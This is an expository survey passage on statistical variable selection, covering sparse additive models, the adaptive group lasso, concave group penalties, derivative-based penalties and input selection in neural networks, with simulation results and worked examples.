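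Additive models also need far less data than unrestricted ones. Stone proved in 1985 that, for a fixed number of inputs, the error of an additive fit falls as fast with the sample size n as the error of a single fitted curve. For curves with two derivatives, the average squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/5), so reducing it tenfold takes about 18 times as much data. For an unrestricted function of ten inputs with the same smoothness, it falls in proportion to n^(−2/7), and the same reduction takes about 3,200 times as much data.

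In 2006 Lin and Zhang introduced COSSO, the component selection and smoothing operator. Each curve fⱼ belongs to its own kernel space, and the penalty is the sum of the curves' norms in those spaces. Unlike kernel ridge regression, COSSO does not square the norms, so the penalty has a kink where an entire curve is zero.

A kernel norm measures both how large a curve is and how much it wiggles, so COSSO's λ controls both the smoothness of the curves and their number. Two sine waves of equal height affect the predictions equally, but if one has half the wavelength, its second derivative is four times as large, and a norm built on second derivatives penalises it about four times as heavily. *Sparse Additive Models* (Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues, 2008) controls the two separately. It penalises each curve by its root mean square over the data, which is the same for both waves, and controls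 smoothness with an ordinary smoothing method.

The algorithm extends backfitting, the standard way to fit additive models. All curves start at zero. Then, for each input in turn, it does the following:

1. Subtract all the other curves from the outcomes, which leaves a residual.
2. Smooth the residual against xⱼ to obtain a provisional curve.
3. Compute the root mean square s of this curve over the data.
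4. Multiply the curve by 1 − λ/s, or replace it with zero if s is at most λ.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero.

The cycle repeats until the curves stop changing. The new steps, 3 and 4, apply group thresholding as before. With λ = 0.2, a provisional curve with s = 0.5 keeps its shape but loses 40 per cent of its height, and one with s = 0.15 is set to zero. If the smoother in step 2 fits straight lines, the procedure reduces to coordinate descent for the lasso. Any other smoother can also be used, but Ravikumar and colleagues' theory covers only least-squares fits to a fixed number of basis functions.

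The main simulation used 150 data points with 200 inputs. Four inputs had an effect, through a sine wave, a parabola, a straight line and a decaying exponential, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Another experiment repeated the selection 200 times at each of a range of sample sizes, with 128 and with 256 inputs. As was already known for the lasso, the method mostly failed to find exactly the right four inputs below a threshold sample size and mostly succeeded above it.

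Results on real data were more mixed. The Boston housing data contain house values and ten inputs for 506 observations. Ravikumar and colleagues added twenty useless inputs, ten of them random numbers and ten shuffled copies of the real inputs. The method removed all twenty, but it also removed four of the original ten: industry, age of the buildings, distance to employment centres and tax rate. No other study of these data had found those four irrelevant. Two of the six inputs it kept were borderline.

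The authors chose λ with a formula that estimates prediction error, and they warned that this probably leads to overfitting, as it does for the lasso. They suggested testing each remaining curve for significance afterwards.

### A second stage for exact selection

Huang, Horowitz and Wei (2010), in *Variable Selection in Nonparametric Additive Models*, aimed for selection consistency, which means that the probability of selecting exactly the relevant inputs tends to one as the sample grows. Ravikumar and colleagues had already proved this for their method, but only if the curves of the irrelevant inputs are hard to approximate with those of the relevant ones. Huang and colleagues objected that nobody knows which basis functions satisfy that condition, and they avoided it by fitting the model twice.

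The first stage applies the group lasso to spline coefficients. With a suitable λ, the probability that it keeps every real input tends to one as the sample grows. The theorem also limits the total number of inputs kept to a fixed multiple of the number of real ones, however many null inputs there are. Because that multiple is greater than one, the first stage may still keep some null inputs no matter how large the sample is.

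The second stage applies Zou's adaptive lasso to groups, dividing λ for each input by the length of that input's coefficient vector from the first stage. Inputs that the first stage removed stay out.

As the amount of data grows, the first-stage lengths of the null inputs shrink to zero, while those of the real inputs stay above a fixed minimum. The null inputs' penalties therefore become very large compared with those of the real inputs. A λ small enough to leave the real curves almost undistorted can then still remove all the null ones, which a single penalty strength cannot do. Huang and colleagues proved that the second stage selects exactly the right inputs with a probability tending to one. It also estimates the curves at the same rate as for a single curve, whereas the first stage's error bound has an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

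The theorem assumes that the number of real inputs is fixed, that each real curve has at least some fixed minimum size, and that the noise rarely takes extreme values. The number of null inputs can grow almost as fast as the exponential of a power of n.

To test the method on finite data, they generated 400 data sets for each setting. Each had 1,000 inputs, but only four affected the output, one through a straight line, one through a parabola and two through waves with more complicated shapes. The table gives the results for 200 data points and independent inputs, with λ chosen by BIC, a criterion that penalizes each additional coefficient.

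| Method | Inputs kept on average | All four real inputs kept | Exactly the right four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive group lasso | 4.15 | 90% | 80% |
| Group lasso | 4.20 | 90% | 58% |
| Lasso on separate spline coefficients | 9.73 | 95% | 18% |
| Lasso on straight lines | 3.35 | 0% | 0% |

The second stage can only remove inputs. Both group methods keep all four real inputs equally often, so the second stage never removed a real input when the first stage had found all four. Its entire gain comes from removing falsely selected inputs. It cannot restore real inputs that the first stage missed, and the first stage missed at least one in 10 per cent of cases. The method in the third row uses the same splines as the first two but penalises each coefficient separately, and it keeps more than twice as many inputs as it should.

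With only 50 data points, the adaptive group lasso still found the exact list in 65 per cent of the data sets, against 32 per cent for the group lasso. Correlation between the inputs lowered these rates more than the smaller sample did. When the four real inputs had correlations of 0.5 with one another, the rates fell to 60 and 30 per cent with 200 points, and to 38 and 20 per cent with 50.

In these data, the true function had 9.7 times the variance of the noise, so a perfect model would explain about 91 per cent of the variation in the outcome, far more than is typical of observational data.

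Huang and colleagues also compared their method, the adaptive group lasso, with COSSO, using fewer inputs because COSSO's algorithm needs fewer inputs than data points. With 200 data points and 10 independent inputs, both methods selected exactly the right inputs in 98 per cent of the data sets. With 100 points and 50 inputs, the adaptive group lasso did so in 81 per cent and COSSO in 11 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the choice of λ, since they used BIC for their own method and cross-validation, which favours prediction, for COSSO. But COSSO also predicted less accurately in that setting, with an average squared error of 6.63 against 1.04.

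### Concave penalties on groups

The SCAD and MCP penalties, the other remedy for shrinkage bias, also extend to groups. Group SCAD and group MCP apply them to the length of each group's coefficient vector. With λ = 1 and γ = 3, group MCP leaves a group with least-squares coefficients (3, 4) unchanged, because its length of 5 exceeds γλ = 3. For a group with coefficients (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, group soft thresholding halves the coefficients to (0.6, 0.8), and MCP then multiplies them by 1.5 to give (0.9, 1.2).

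These formulas hold only if the basis functions within each group are orthonormal. An analyst can always transform them to make them orthonormal, but Lee, Oh and Kim point out in *Sparse optimization for nonconvex group penalized estimation* that this changes the problem. The penalty then applies to the size of the group's contribution to the predictions instead of the size of its original coefficients. For an additive model this is arguably an improvement, because the contribution is the curve itself, and its size does not depend on the choice of basis functions. When the original coefficients matter, the analyst can use Lee and colleagues' algorithm, which works much like the local linear approximation, with a group lasso at each step.

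A test of the penalties used 100 data points and 100 groups of five coefficients, only two of which were relevant groups. With orthonormal groups and λ = 0.1, the group lasso kept 8.6 groups on average, group SCAD 6.1 and group MCP 5.8. At λ = 0.5, all three kept 1.3 on average, so they usually missed a relevant group. The two concave penalties, group SCAD and group MCP, selected fewer irrelevant groups at the lower λ, but they still needed a well-chosen λ.

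*Robust Variable Selection in High-dimensional Nonparametric Additive Model*, from 2025, continues the work on additive models with concave penalties. It combines group SCAD on spline coefficients with protection against outliers. Under squared error, a single outlier can distort the fitted curves, so the method gives each point a weight of exp(−νe²/2), where e is the point's distance from the fitted function in standard deviations of the noise and ν is chosen from the data. With ν = 0.2, the weight is 0.90 at one standard deviation and 0.002 at eight.

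In a simulation with 250 data points and 15 inputs, eight of which affected the response, the robust method with BIC kept 98 per cent of the relevant inputs and removed 92 per cent of the irrelevant ones. When 5 per cent of the errors were shifted by eight standard deviations, it kept 99 per cent and removed 92 per cent. GAMSEL, an earlier selection method for additive models that uses squared error, kept all the relevant inputs in both cases, but removed only 13 per cent of the irrelevant ones without the outliers and 14 per cent with them. The outliers raised GAMSEL's prediction error from 1.27 to 2.04 times the noise variance, and the robust method's from 1.29 to 1.53 times.

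The theory is weaker than that for the adaptive group lasso. It proves only that some local minimum has the right zeros, like Fan and Li's result for SCAD. The weighting also makes the training error itself non-convex, which can create more false minima.

### A product of two inputs

All these methods share a blind spot that no choice of penalty can remove. Suppose that the outcome is

y = x₁ × x₂

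where x₁ and x₂ are independent and both average zero. The best curve for x₁ in an additive model is the average outcome at each value of x₁. Because the inputs are independent, this average is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero for every x₁. The best curve for x₂ is zero for the same reason.

In the simplest case, two inputs are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. Whether x₁ is −1 or +1, the outcome y is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so x₁ alone does not help to predict y. A sparse additive model will drop both inputs, even though together they determine y completely.

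Ravikumar and colleagues proved that, given enough data, their method predicts as well as the best additive function of a given size, even if the true function is not additive. The theorem still holds here, but the best additive function in this case is the constant zero.

The example depends on the inputs being centred at zero. If both had an average of 1, their product would equal 1 + u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the deviations from that average. An additive model would fit the linear terms u₁ and u₂, correctly select both inputs and miss only u₁u₂. Most real interactions also combine additive and non-additive parts, so additive methods often select interacting inputs even though they predict from them imperfectly.

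One remedy, which COSSO allows, is to add a function of each pair of inputs to the model. A hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so adding a function for each combination soon becomes impractical. When Rosasco and colleagues ran COSSO with pairs on their simulated data, the software never converged. Selecting pairs also brings back the problem that a model with few terms can still use many inputs, since each pair can add two new ones.

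### Penalising derivatives

Rosasco and colleagues avoided listing the interactions by penalising partial derivatives, which reveal whether a smooth function ignores an input whatever form the function takes. In 2013 they proposed to minimise

average squared error + λ Σⱼ √( (1/n) Σᵢ (∂f/∂xⱼ at data point i)² ) + τ‖f‖²

The function f comes from a kernel space over all the inputs, and ‖f‖ is its norm there. Each root is the root mean square, over the n data points, of the derivative with respect to one input. For a linear function, the derivative with respect to xⱼ is the coefficient of xⱼ, so the middle term becomes the lasso's penalty. For f = x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂. If both inputs have variance 1, each adds about 1 to the sum of roots, and every other input adds nothing.

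The n derivatives with respect to one input form a group, and the square root encourages them to become zero together. Summing the absolute values of all the derivatives would also produce zeros, but scattered ones. The function could then be flat in x₁ at some points and in x₂ at others, and so still use both inputs.

Kernel spaces make the computation possible because the derivative of f at a data point is as easy to calculate as its value. The minimiser is a weighted sum of n kernel functions, one centred at each data point, and their derivatives with respect to each of the d inputs. It has n + nd coefficients, or 2,100 for 100 data points and 20 inputs.

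The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first changes f slightly to reduce the squared error and the norm. The second reduces the derivatives, as soft thresholding reduces coefficients in the lasso. The lasso needs only a single formula for this, but here the derivatives all belong to the same function and none can change alone, so the second step needs its own loop. The loop keeps a vector of n numbers for each input and scales down any vector whose length exceeds a fixed limit set by λ. At the solution, if an input's vector is strictly shorter than this limit, the derivative with respect to that input is zero at every data point. Checking the vectors is more reliable than looking for zero derivatives, because an approximate solution rarely makes them exactly zero.

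In their experiments, Rosasco and colleagues then refitted the function by kernel ridge regression on the selected inputs.

They tested the method on data whose outcome was x₁x₂ plus noise, with 20 independent inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, and between 20 and 80 data points. They measured selection error as the average of the share of relevant inputs missed and the share of irrelevant inputs kept, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. With a kernel that allows only linear functions, the error stayed at 0.5 even with 80 data points. With polynomial kernels of degree 2 to 6, it fell as the number of data points increased. A higher degree than necessary made selection somewhat harder, but degrees 4, 5 and 6 performed about the same.

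Another experiment compared penalizing terms with penalizing inputs. It used 30 data points with 10 inputs, only three of which affected the output, and fitted polynomials of degree 2, which have 66 coefficients including the constant. As the true function used more of the possible terms in those three inputs, the ordinary lasso on the 66 coefficients became worse at both selection and prediction. The derivative penalty's performance did not change, because the number of relevant inputs stayed the same.

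The derivative penalty did worse than specialised methods on simpler functions. A sparse additive method did better when the true function was a sum of the squares of four of the 40 inputs, and the lasso on polynomial terms did better when it was a sum of products of pairs of inputs. The derivative penalty's clearest success was on a ring-shaped function of 2 out of 20 inputs, where it was the only method compared that recovered the shape from 100 data points. On seven real data sets, it mostly predicted about as well as kernel ridge regression while using fewer inputs, although it kept nearly all of them on a set of stock prices.

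The main theorem on selection shows that if λ falls towards zero slowly enough as the data grow, the probability that the method keeps every relevant input tends to one. Rosasco and colleagues called the method a safe filter, but left open whether it also removes all the irrelevant inputs. Memory also limits the method, because the algorithm uses a table with nd rows and nd columns, which would have 10¹² entries for 10,000 data points and 100 inputs.

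### Objections to the derivative penalty

Follain and Bach raised three objections in 2023. The first is that the derivative penalty works only alongside the norm penalty τ‖f‖², which adds a second setting to choose.

An experiment by Rosasco and colleagues shows why the norm penalty is needed. They generated 20 data points with two inputs, where the outcome was x₁² plus noise and x₂ stayed close to 0. The training error and the derivatives at the data points therefore gave little information about f away from the line x₂ = 0. Without the norm penalty, the method selected both inputs. With it, the method selected only x₁. In a further test with 20 inputs, selection and prediction were both poor when the norm penalty was too weak but changed little over a wide range of higher values, so the penalty's strength does not need precise tuning.

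The objection that the usual kernel spaces exclude functions of one input is more serious, at least for the Gaussian kernel. Every function in a Gaussian space approaches zero far from the origin in all directions. A function that ignores x₂ stays constant as x₂ grows, so it can belong to the space only if it is zero everywhere, and the same is true for any other input. The fit can come close to a sparse function within the range of the data, but its norm grows as it gets closer, so the norm penalty discourages the functions that the method is meant to find.

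This also affects the theorem about keeping every relevant input, which assumes that the space contains a best function. If the true function depends on only 2 of 20 inputs and the data fill a region of the input space, a Gaussian space contains no best function, only better and better approximations. In practice, refitting with a kernel that compares data points only on the selected inputs avoids the problem, because the resulting function ignores the other inputs exactly.

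The last objection is that the penalty checks the derivative only at the data points. Between them the function is free to change, as the example with two separate intervals showed. Inputs that take few values are the most exposed. Let x₁ be a yes-or-no answer coded as 0 or 1, and consider

f(x) = (1 − cos πx₁)/2

This function rises from 0 to 1 between the two answers, but its slope is zero at both. The derivative penalty on x₁ is therefore zero, even though the prediction depends on x₁ alone. Only the norm penalty discourages such a function.

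For inputs that vary continuously, the gap closes as the amount of data grows. Rosasco and colleagues proved that, among functions whose norm stays below a fixed limit, the penalty computed at the data points approaches its average over the whole distribution. The limit is essential because a function that can wiggle without restriction can be flat at any finite number of points. Follain and Bach penalised the coefficients of a Hermite polynomial expansion instead of derivatives at data points, so that a zero coefficient removes its term everywhere.

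## Switching off the inputs of a neural network, 2017 to 2025

Additive models cannot represent products of inputs. The derivative penalty of Rosasco and colleagues can detect them, but it needs too much memory for large data sets. A neural network can represent interactions without having them listed in advance, and for a fixed number of units, the number of coefficients grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Researchers have therefore put group penalties on the first layer of these networks. But many different sets of weights can give the same function, which changes the effect of a penalty on the weights.

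### One group of weights for each input

A neural network computes its prediction in layers. Each unit of the first layer forms a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. A common choice for this function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units of the next layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and the final layer combines the previous layer's outputs into the prediction f(x).

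If the first layer has ten units, input j has ten weights there, one for each unit. Write Wⱼ for the vector of these ten weights. The input enters the function nowhere else, so if Wⱼ is zero, f ignores xⱼ, however complicated the later layers are. The natural group penalty is therefore

λ × (‖W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ + … + ‖W_d‖)

Removing inputs also removes most of the coefficients. A network with 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of ten and five units has 10,071 coefficients, and 10,000 of them are first-layer weights. The same network with four inputs has 111.

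A network can also ignore an input whose weights are not zero, for instance when two identical units cancel each other out in the next layer. But scaling Wⱼ has the same effect on f as scaling xⱼ by the same factor, so if f ignores xⱼ, shrinking Wⱼ to zero changes no prediction and lowers the group lasso penalty. At a minimum of the penalised error, f therefore ignores exactly those inputs whose groups are zero.

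As with polynomial terms, the ordinary lasso is a poor way to switch off an input because it penalizes each weight separately. Dinh and Ho (2020) point out in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* that it does not push all of an input's connections to zero together. If each of ten weights had a 90 per cent chance of being zero, independently of the others, all ten would be zero only 35 per cent of the time.

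### Many inputs, few of them real

Several research teams had already applied the group lasso to neural networks when Feng and Simon proposed using a sparse group lasso in 2017. It adds the absolute values of the individual weights to the group penalty. The group penalty can remove an input, and the added term can cut some connections of an input that stays. Dinh and Ho note that Feng and Simon also penalised the later layers.

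Feng and Simon wanted to use neural networks on problems with far more inputs than data points, where most statisticians would not have considered a network. They proved that the excess risk (how much worse the fitted network predicts than the best network of its kind) grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 multiplies the number of first-layer weights by 100 but only doubles the logarithm, from 4.6 to 9.2. In their simulations and data analyses, the method beat existing flexible methods when the data contained complex interactions among several inputs.

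They also proved that the weights of irrelevant inputs converge to zero as the data grow. This is weaker than selection consistency, because a weight can keep shrinking without ever being exactly zero. The lasso with a single coefficient shows the difference. If λ always equals one standard deviation of the noise in the least-squares estimate, both shrink as n grows, and so does any nonzero coefficient given to an irrelevant input. But at every n, an irrelevant input has a 32 per cent chance of getting a nonzero coefficient.

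Dinh and Ho closed this gap with an adaptive group lasso, the two-step method that Huang, Horowitz and Wei had used for additive models. Their proof assumes a fixed number of inputs and a network built from analytic functions, which excludes the ReLU. It also requires that every combination of input values be possible, so no input can be an exact copy of another. If one were, the data could not show which of the two the outcome depends on.

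### The rescaling loophole

If a group penalty applies only to the first layer of a ReLU network, training can shrink the penalty without switching off any inputs. Since max(0, z/10) is a tenth of max(0, z), dividing all the first-layer weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves f unchanged at every point. The training error stays the same and the penalty falls to a tenth of its value.

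In a network with one input and one unit, f(x) = v × max(0, wx), the weights w = 2 and v = 3 give a slope of 6 for positive x, as do w = 0.2 and v = 30, and w = 0.002 and v = 3,000. A lasso penalty on w is a thousand times smaller in the last case than in the first. The penalised error therefore has no minimum, because it can get arbitrarily close to the unpenalised training error while the function still uses every input. The concave penalties have the same problem, since they also approach zero as the weights do.

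In practice, training stops long before the weights reach such extremes. The penalty still removes inputs, but which ones it removes depends on the step size and stopping time as well as on λ.

A ridge penalty on the later weights closes the loophole, because it makes large values of v costly. For a single path with no biases and positive weights, fix the product c = vw, which is all that matters to the function. The total penalty is

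λw + τ(c/w)²

Its slope in w is λ − 2τc²/w³, which is zero at

w = (2τc²/λ)^(1/3)

At this point the ridge term is exactly half the size of the lasso term, so the smallest possible penalty for an effect of size c is

(3/2) × (2τλ²)^(1/3) × c^(2/3)

For λ = 1 and τ = ½, this simplifies to 1.5 × c^(2/3):

| Effect c | First weight w | Second weight v | Smallest penalty | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
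| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 9 | 3 | 13.5 | 0.33 |

The penalty is convex in each weight but concave in the effect. If the effect is eight times as large, the penalty is only four times as large, and it pulls the effect toward zero half as strongly. A lasso penalty on a network's first layer and a ridge penalty on its second therefore act together on a single path like one of the power penalties with exponent r below 1, here r = 2/3.

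The exponent r depends on the number of layers. Adding a second hidden layer, also with a ridge penalty, gives r = ½ by the same calculation. If the original path instead has a ridge penalty on both weights and no lasso penalty, the best choice is w = v = √c, and the smallest penalty is 2τc. A ridge penalty on the weights of such a path is therefore equivalent to a lasso penalty on its effect.

This concavity does not protect real inputs from shrinkage as SCAD and MCP do, because in a real network many inputs feed the same unit and share its outgoing weight v. If input j has the effect cⱼ = vwⱼ, the smallest penalty for one unit is proportional to

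(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_d|)^(2/3)

The power now applies to the sum, so the penalty pulls equally on all the unit's inputs, whether their effects are large or small, as the lasso does. Worse, the pull weakens as the sum grows. With λ = 1 and τ = ½ as before, the pull on the unit's other inputs is a third as strong when the real effects add up to 27 as when the total is 1. A null input is therefore harder to remove when it shares a unit with strong real ones.

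### A skip connection and random gates

LassoNet, which Lemhadri, Tibshirani and two colleagues published in 2021, ties the network to a linear regression. Its function has two parts:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + g(x)

The linear part is a skip connection, which links the inputs directly to the output, bypassing the hidden layers. The function g is an ordinary neural network. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values |θⱼ|, as in the lasso. A constraint connects the two parts by limiting each first-layer weight of input j to at most M × |θⱼ| in absolute value.

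If the linear coefficient θⱼ is zero, all the first-layer weights of input j must be zero, so f ignores the input. With M = 10 and θⱼ = 0.05, those weights can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. At M = 0, only the linear part remains and the method is the ordinary lasso. As M grows, the constraint loosens, and a small linear coefficient is enough to let the network use an input.

The constraint requires a nonzero linear coefficient even for inputs that have only a nonlinear effect. If the outcome is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs average zero, a linear regression gives both a coefficient of zero. LassoNet must still make θ₁ and θ₂ nonzero before g can use the inputs, and g must then cancel the unwanted linear terms. Two ReLU units are enough to represent a linear term, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z. For the same reason, the constraint alone does not close the rescaling loophole. Given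 a few spare units, one can shrink θⱼ and the first-layer weights together, enlarge the later weights, and let g supply the missing linear part.

Later designs also use the skip connection. *Hierarchical sparse spatiotemporal graph neural network for brain graph classification* describes GroupLassoNet, which imposes sparsity constraints through such connections and adds group penalties in every layer.

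Stochastic gates, which Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoid penalties on weights. They multiply each input by a random gate zⱼ between 0 and 1 before it enters the network. During training, the gate is

zⱼ = μⱼ + noise, cut off at 0 and 1

where μⱼ is a number that the training adjusts and the noise is drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution. The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates, that is, the sum of the probabilities that zⱼ is above zero. Once training ends, the noise disappears, and an input stays only if its μⱼ is positive. *Biobjective gradient descent for feature selection on high dimension, low sample size* sums up the idea in a line: an open gate marks an important feature.

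With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a gate with μⱼ = 1 is open 98 per cent of the time during training. Its penalty hardly changes if μⱼ rises further, so the penalty has little effect on an input that is firmly in the model. The noise also discourages rescaling. If μⱼ were lowered to 0.1 and the first-layer weights multiplied by ten, the gate would be shut 42 per cent of the time and often well above 0.1 the rest of the time. The predictions would then vary widely from one draw to the next, and the training error would rise.

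### Group MCP and group SCAD on the first layer

Bui et al. (2020) had already put SCAD and other non-convex penalties into the sparse group lasso for networks. They wanted more accurate or more compact networks, and their penalties covered the weights of the network in general. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, used concave penalties to choose inputs. They minimise

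training error + P(‖W₁‖) + … + P(‖W_d‖) + τ × sum of squared weights

where P is the MCP or SCAD penalty. The training error is the average squared error for a numerical outcome, and they replace it with other standard measures of misfit for yes-or-no outcomes and survival times.

They replace the group lasso because its shrinkage bias lets in unimportant inputs, as it does in linear regression. Under MCP, every input with ‖Wⱼ‖ above γλ adds the same amount, γλ²/2, to the penalty, so the penalty on these strong inputs depends only on how many there are. In the shared unit described above, MCP pulls a short Wⱼ toward zero but not a long one, whereas the group lasso pulls equally on both.

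Ordinary gradient descent rarely produces exact zeros, because its steps jump back and forth across the kink. Luo and Halabi therefore split each step in two:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the smooth part of the objective.
2. Apply the group thresholding rule to each Wⱼ.

For the group lasso, the threshold is the step size times λ, so with a step size of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, thresholding shortens each Wⱼ by 0.0001 per step. The network keeps using an input only if the gradient steps keep restoring the length that thresholding removes.

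The result depends heavily on the starting point, because a network's training error has many local minima even without a penalty. Luo and Halabi start with a small λ, at which the network uses nearly all the inputs. They then raise λ in small steps, start each fit from the previous solution, and discard inputs as their groups reach zero, until none are left. LassoNet also moves from dense to sparse, while Zhang's algorithm for MCP in linear regression goes from no inputs to all of them.

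A network without inputs is a bad starting point for training because it reveals only linear effects. When all first-layer weights are zero, every unit has a constant output, and a small change in the weights of xⱼ adds a multiple of xⱼ to the function. This reduces the training error only if xⱼ is correlated with the outcome. Training from an empty network can therefore miss products of inputs, just as an additive model does. A dense starting network can learn these interactions before the penalty begins to remove inputs.

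The whole path need not take longer than training one ordinary network. With 1,000 inputs, Luo and Halabi train the network without selection for 5,000 passes through the data. Their path has 50 values of λ with 200 passes each, or 10,000 passes in total. If the number of inputs falls steadily along the path, the average pass involves only 500 of them, so the total computation is the same. It is usually less, because most inputs drop out early. This is the computation for one ridge strength τ. In the simulations they tried ten, and chose λ and τ together by the prediction error on a held-out fifth of the training data.

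### Four real inputs among a thousand

The main simulation in the 2023 version uses the function

f(x) = log(|x₁| + 0.1) + x₁x₂ + x₂ + exp(x₃ + x₄)

All inputs are independent and normally distributed, and only these four matter. Luo and Halabi generated 200 data sets for each setting. They simulated a numerical outcome equal to f plus noise, a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends on f, and a survival time for which f determines the risk of death over time. Each network had two hidden layers of ten and five units. The table gives the results for 500 data points and 1,000 inputs. A fifth of the survival times are censored, meaning that observation ends before the death.

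| Method | Numerical outcome: inputs kept | Real inputs missed | Yes-or-no outcome: inputs kept | Real inputs missed | Survival: inputs kept | Real inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 245.0 | 29.2% | 165.4 | 21.5% | 170.6 | 18.0% |
| Stochastic gates | 19.2 | 12.1% | 40.9 | 15.6% | – | – |
| Group MCP | 4.1 | 5.8% | 6.5 | 16.2% | 4.2 | 2.6% |
| Group SCAD | 4.1 | 7.1% | 6.8 | 16.8% | 4.1 | 3.5% |

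For the numerical outcome, group MCP kept an average of about 3.8 of the four real inputs and about 0.3 false ones. The group lasso kept 2.8 real inputs and about 242 false ones, and its results varied across data sets with a standard deviation of 99 inputs. Stochastic gates have no entry for survival because they kept either all the inputs or none.

More data did not help the group lasso discard inputs. Out of 20 inputs, it kept an average of 17.7 with 300 data points and 19.3 with 500, while group MCP kept 4.2 in both cases. Stochastic gates did well with 20 inputs, keeping about five. They had trouble with 1,000 inputs, which fits a remark in *Biobjective gradient descent for feature selection on high dimension, low sample size* that most selection methods based on deep networks need a lot of training data and fail when there are many inputs and few data points.

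The networks with concave penalties predicted about as well as a network given only the four real inputs. In most settings they also predicted better than random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, even when the forests were given only the four real inputs. The network without selection predicted worst throughout. The group lasso predicted well with 20 inputs but overfitted with 1,000.

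The data favour any method that can fit curves and interactions. For the numerical outcome, f has about fifty times the variance of the noise, so a perfect model would explain about 98 per cent of the variation. The term exp(x₃ + x₄) alone accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance of f, so a method could miss x₁ and x₂ and still predict well. This may be why the group lasso missed more than one real input on average. The yes-or-no outcomes carry less information, and for these the concave penalties missed about one real input in six, slightly more than stochastic gates did.

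Luo and Halabi also tried correlated inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halves with each further step. For the numerical outcome, group MCP still kept 4.0 inputs on average, but the share of real inputs it missed rose from 5.8 to 13.4 per cent. The group lasso kept 290 inputs and stochastic gates kept 87. This is a mild test compared with genetic data, where a real input may have dozens of near copies. Here the four real inputs are next to one another, and only a few null inputs have a noticeable correlation with any of them. Input 10, for example, has a correlation of less than 0.02 with input 4.

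All these results come from one function, and the people who designed the winning method ran the comparison. They also report no results for the strongest alternatives. These are the adaptive group lasso and the group lasso with refitting, the two remedies for shrinkage that need no concave penalty, and LassoNet, which performed well in a 2024 benchmark on synthetic data. Most other selection methods based on deep networks struggled in that benchmark, even with simple data sets. The gap between 245 inputs and four is therefore good evidence against the plain group lasso with λ chosen for prediction, but weaker evidence that a network needs a concave penalty.

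### Prostate cancer survival

Luo and Halabi applied the method to a clinical trial of chemotherapy, with or without the drug bevacizumab, in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone treatment. The trial had recorded 498,801 single-letter variants in the patients' DNA. Luo and Halabi used 181 variants in genes that repair DNA damage and 444 that earlier publications had singled out, together with eight clinical measurements already known to predict survival. The network had 635 input variables for 631 patients.

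They split the patients at random 100 times, into 526 for training and 105 for testing, and measured how well each fitted function ranked the test patients by their risk of dying. Group SCAD predicted best, though the other concave penalty and the group lasso performed similarly. The network without selection did poorly. The clearest difference was again that the group lasso selected more inputs. Group SCAD selected most of the significant clinical measurements and some of the important DNA variants.

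Nobody knows which inputs are truly relevant to these patients' survival, so the result supports only the claim that a shorter list of inputs predicted survival no worse than a longer one. The summary of group SCAD's choices includes every input that it selected in at least 10 of the 100 splits. An analyst with only one fit could not tell an input selected in 10 splits from one selected in nearly all of them.

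A clinical measurement with several categories, such as the site of the disease, enters the network as several yes-or-no inputs. Luo and Halabi acknowledge that the penalty can keep one of these inputs and drop the others, as the clinical data showed. Putting all the weights that leave these inputs in one group would let the penalty remove the measurement as a whole. Luo and Halabi also expect training to become infeasible with hundreds of millions of inputs. They recommend screening the inputs first, much as they used prior knowledge to cut the DNA variants to 625.

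### Sevens, eights and their pixels

When the inputs are pixels, a reader can see which ones a method selects. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits whose images each have 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. Luo and Halabi trained networks to tell sevens from eights using 250 images of each. They added strong random noise to every pixel, because edge pixels are otherwise almost always blank and any method could discard them. They repeated this with 100 random samples, tested each fit on 2,002 other images, and mapped how often each method selected each pixel.

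All three group penalties had a median accuracy above 91 per cent and beat stochastic gates, random forests and the network without selection. Their maps are bright in the middle of the image, where the strokes of the two digits differ. The group lasso also selected many pixels outside this area, which the two concave penalties selected much less often.

These maps show where the selected pixels fall over 100 fits. This is a sensible check, since a pixel at the edge of a noisy image carries almost no information about the digit, but it does not show that any single fit found the right pixels. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a network can use one and ignore the next, and a network fitted to another sample may do the opposite. A map averaged over such fits looks smooth even if each fit used only a few scattered pixels.

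### Guarantees for sparse networks

Luo and Halabi published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It adds finite-sample theoretical guarantees of correct selection and accurate prediction, which hold for a given number of data points and not only in the limit of endless data. Dinh and Ho's theorem keeps the inputs fixed while the data grow, so it has little bearing on a problem with 1,000 inputs and 500 data points. Like Fan and Li's theorem on SCAD, these guarantees are most useful if they cover the solution that the training algorithm actually reaches.

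Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, studied a simpler kind of network, a weighted sum of learned curves that each depend on one input. Their method keeps only a few of these curves. They bounded how much worse the network can perform on new data than on the training data. The bound grows linearly with the number of selected curves but only logarithmically with the number of inputs. Under mild conditions, it does not depend on the number of weights in the networks that produce the curves, so an analyst can make those networks large without weakening the guarantee.

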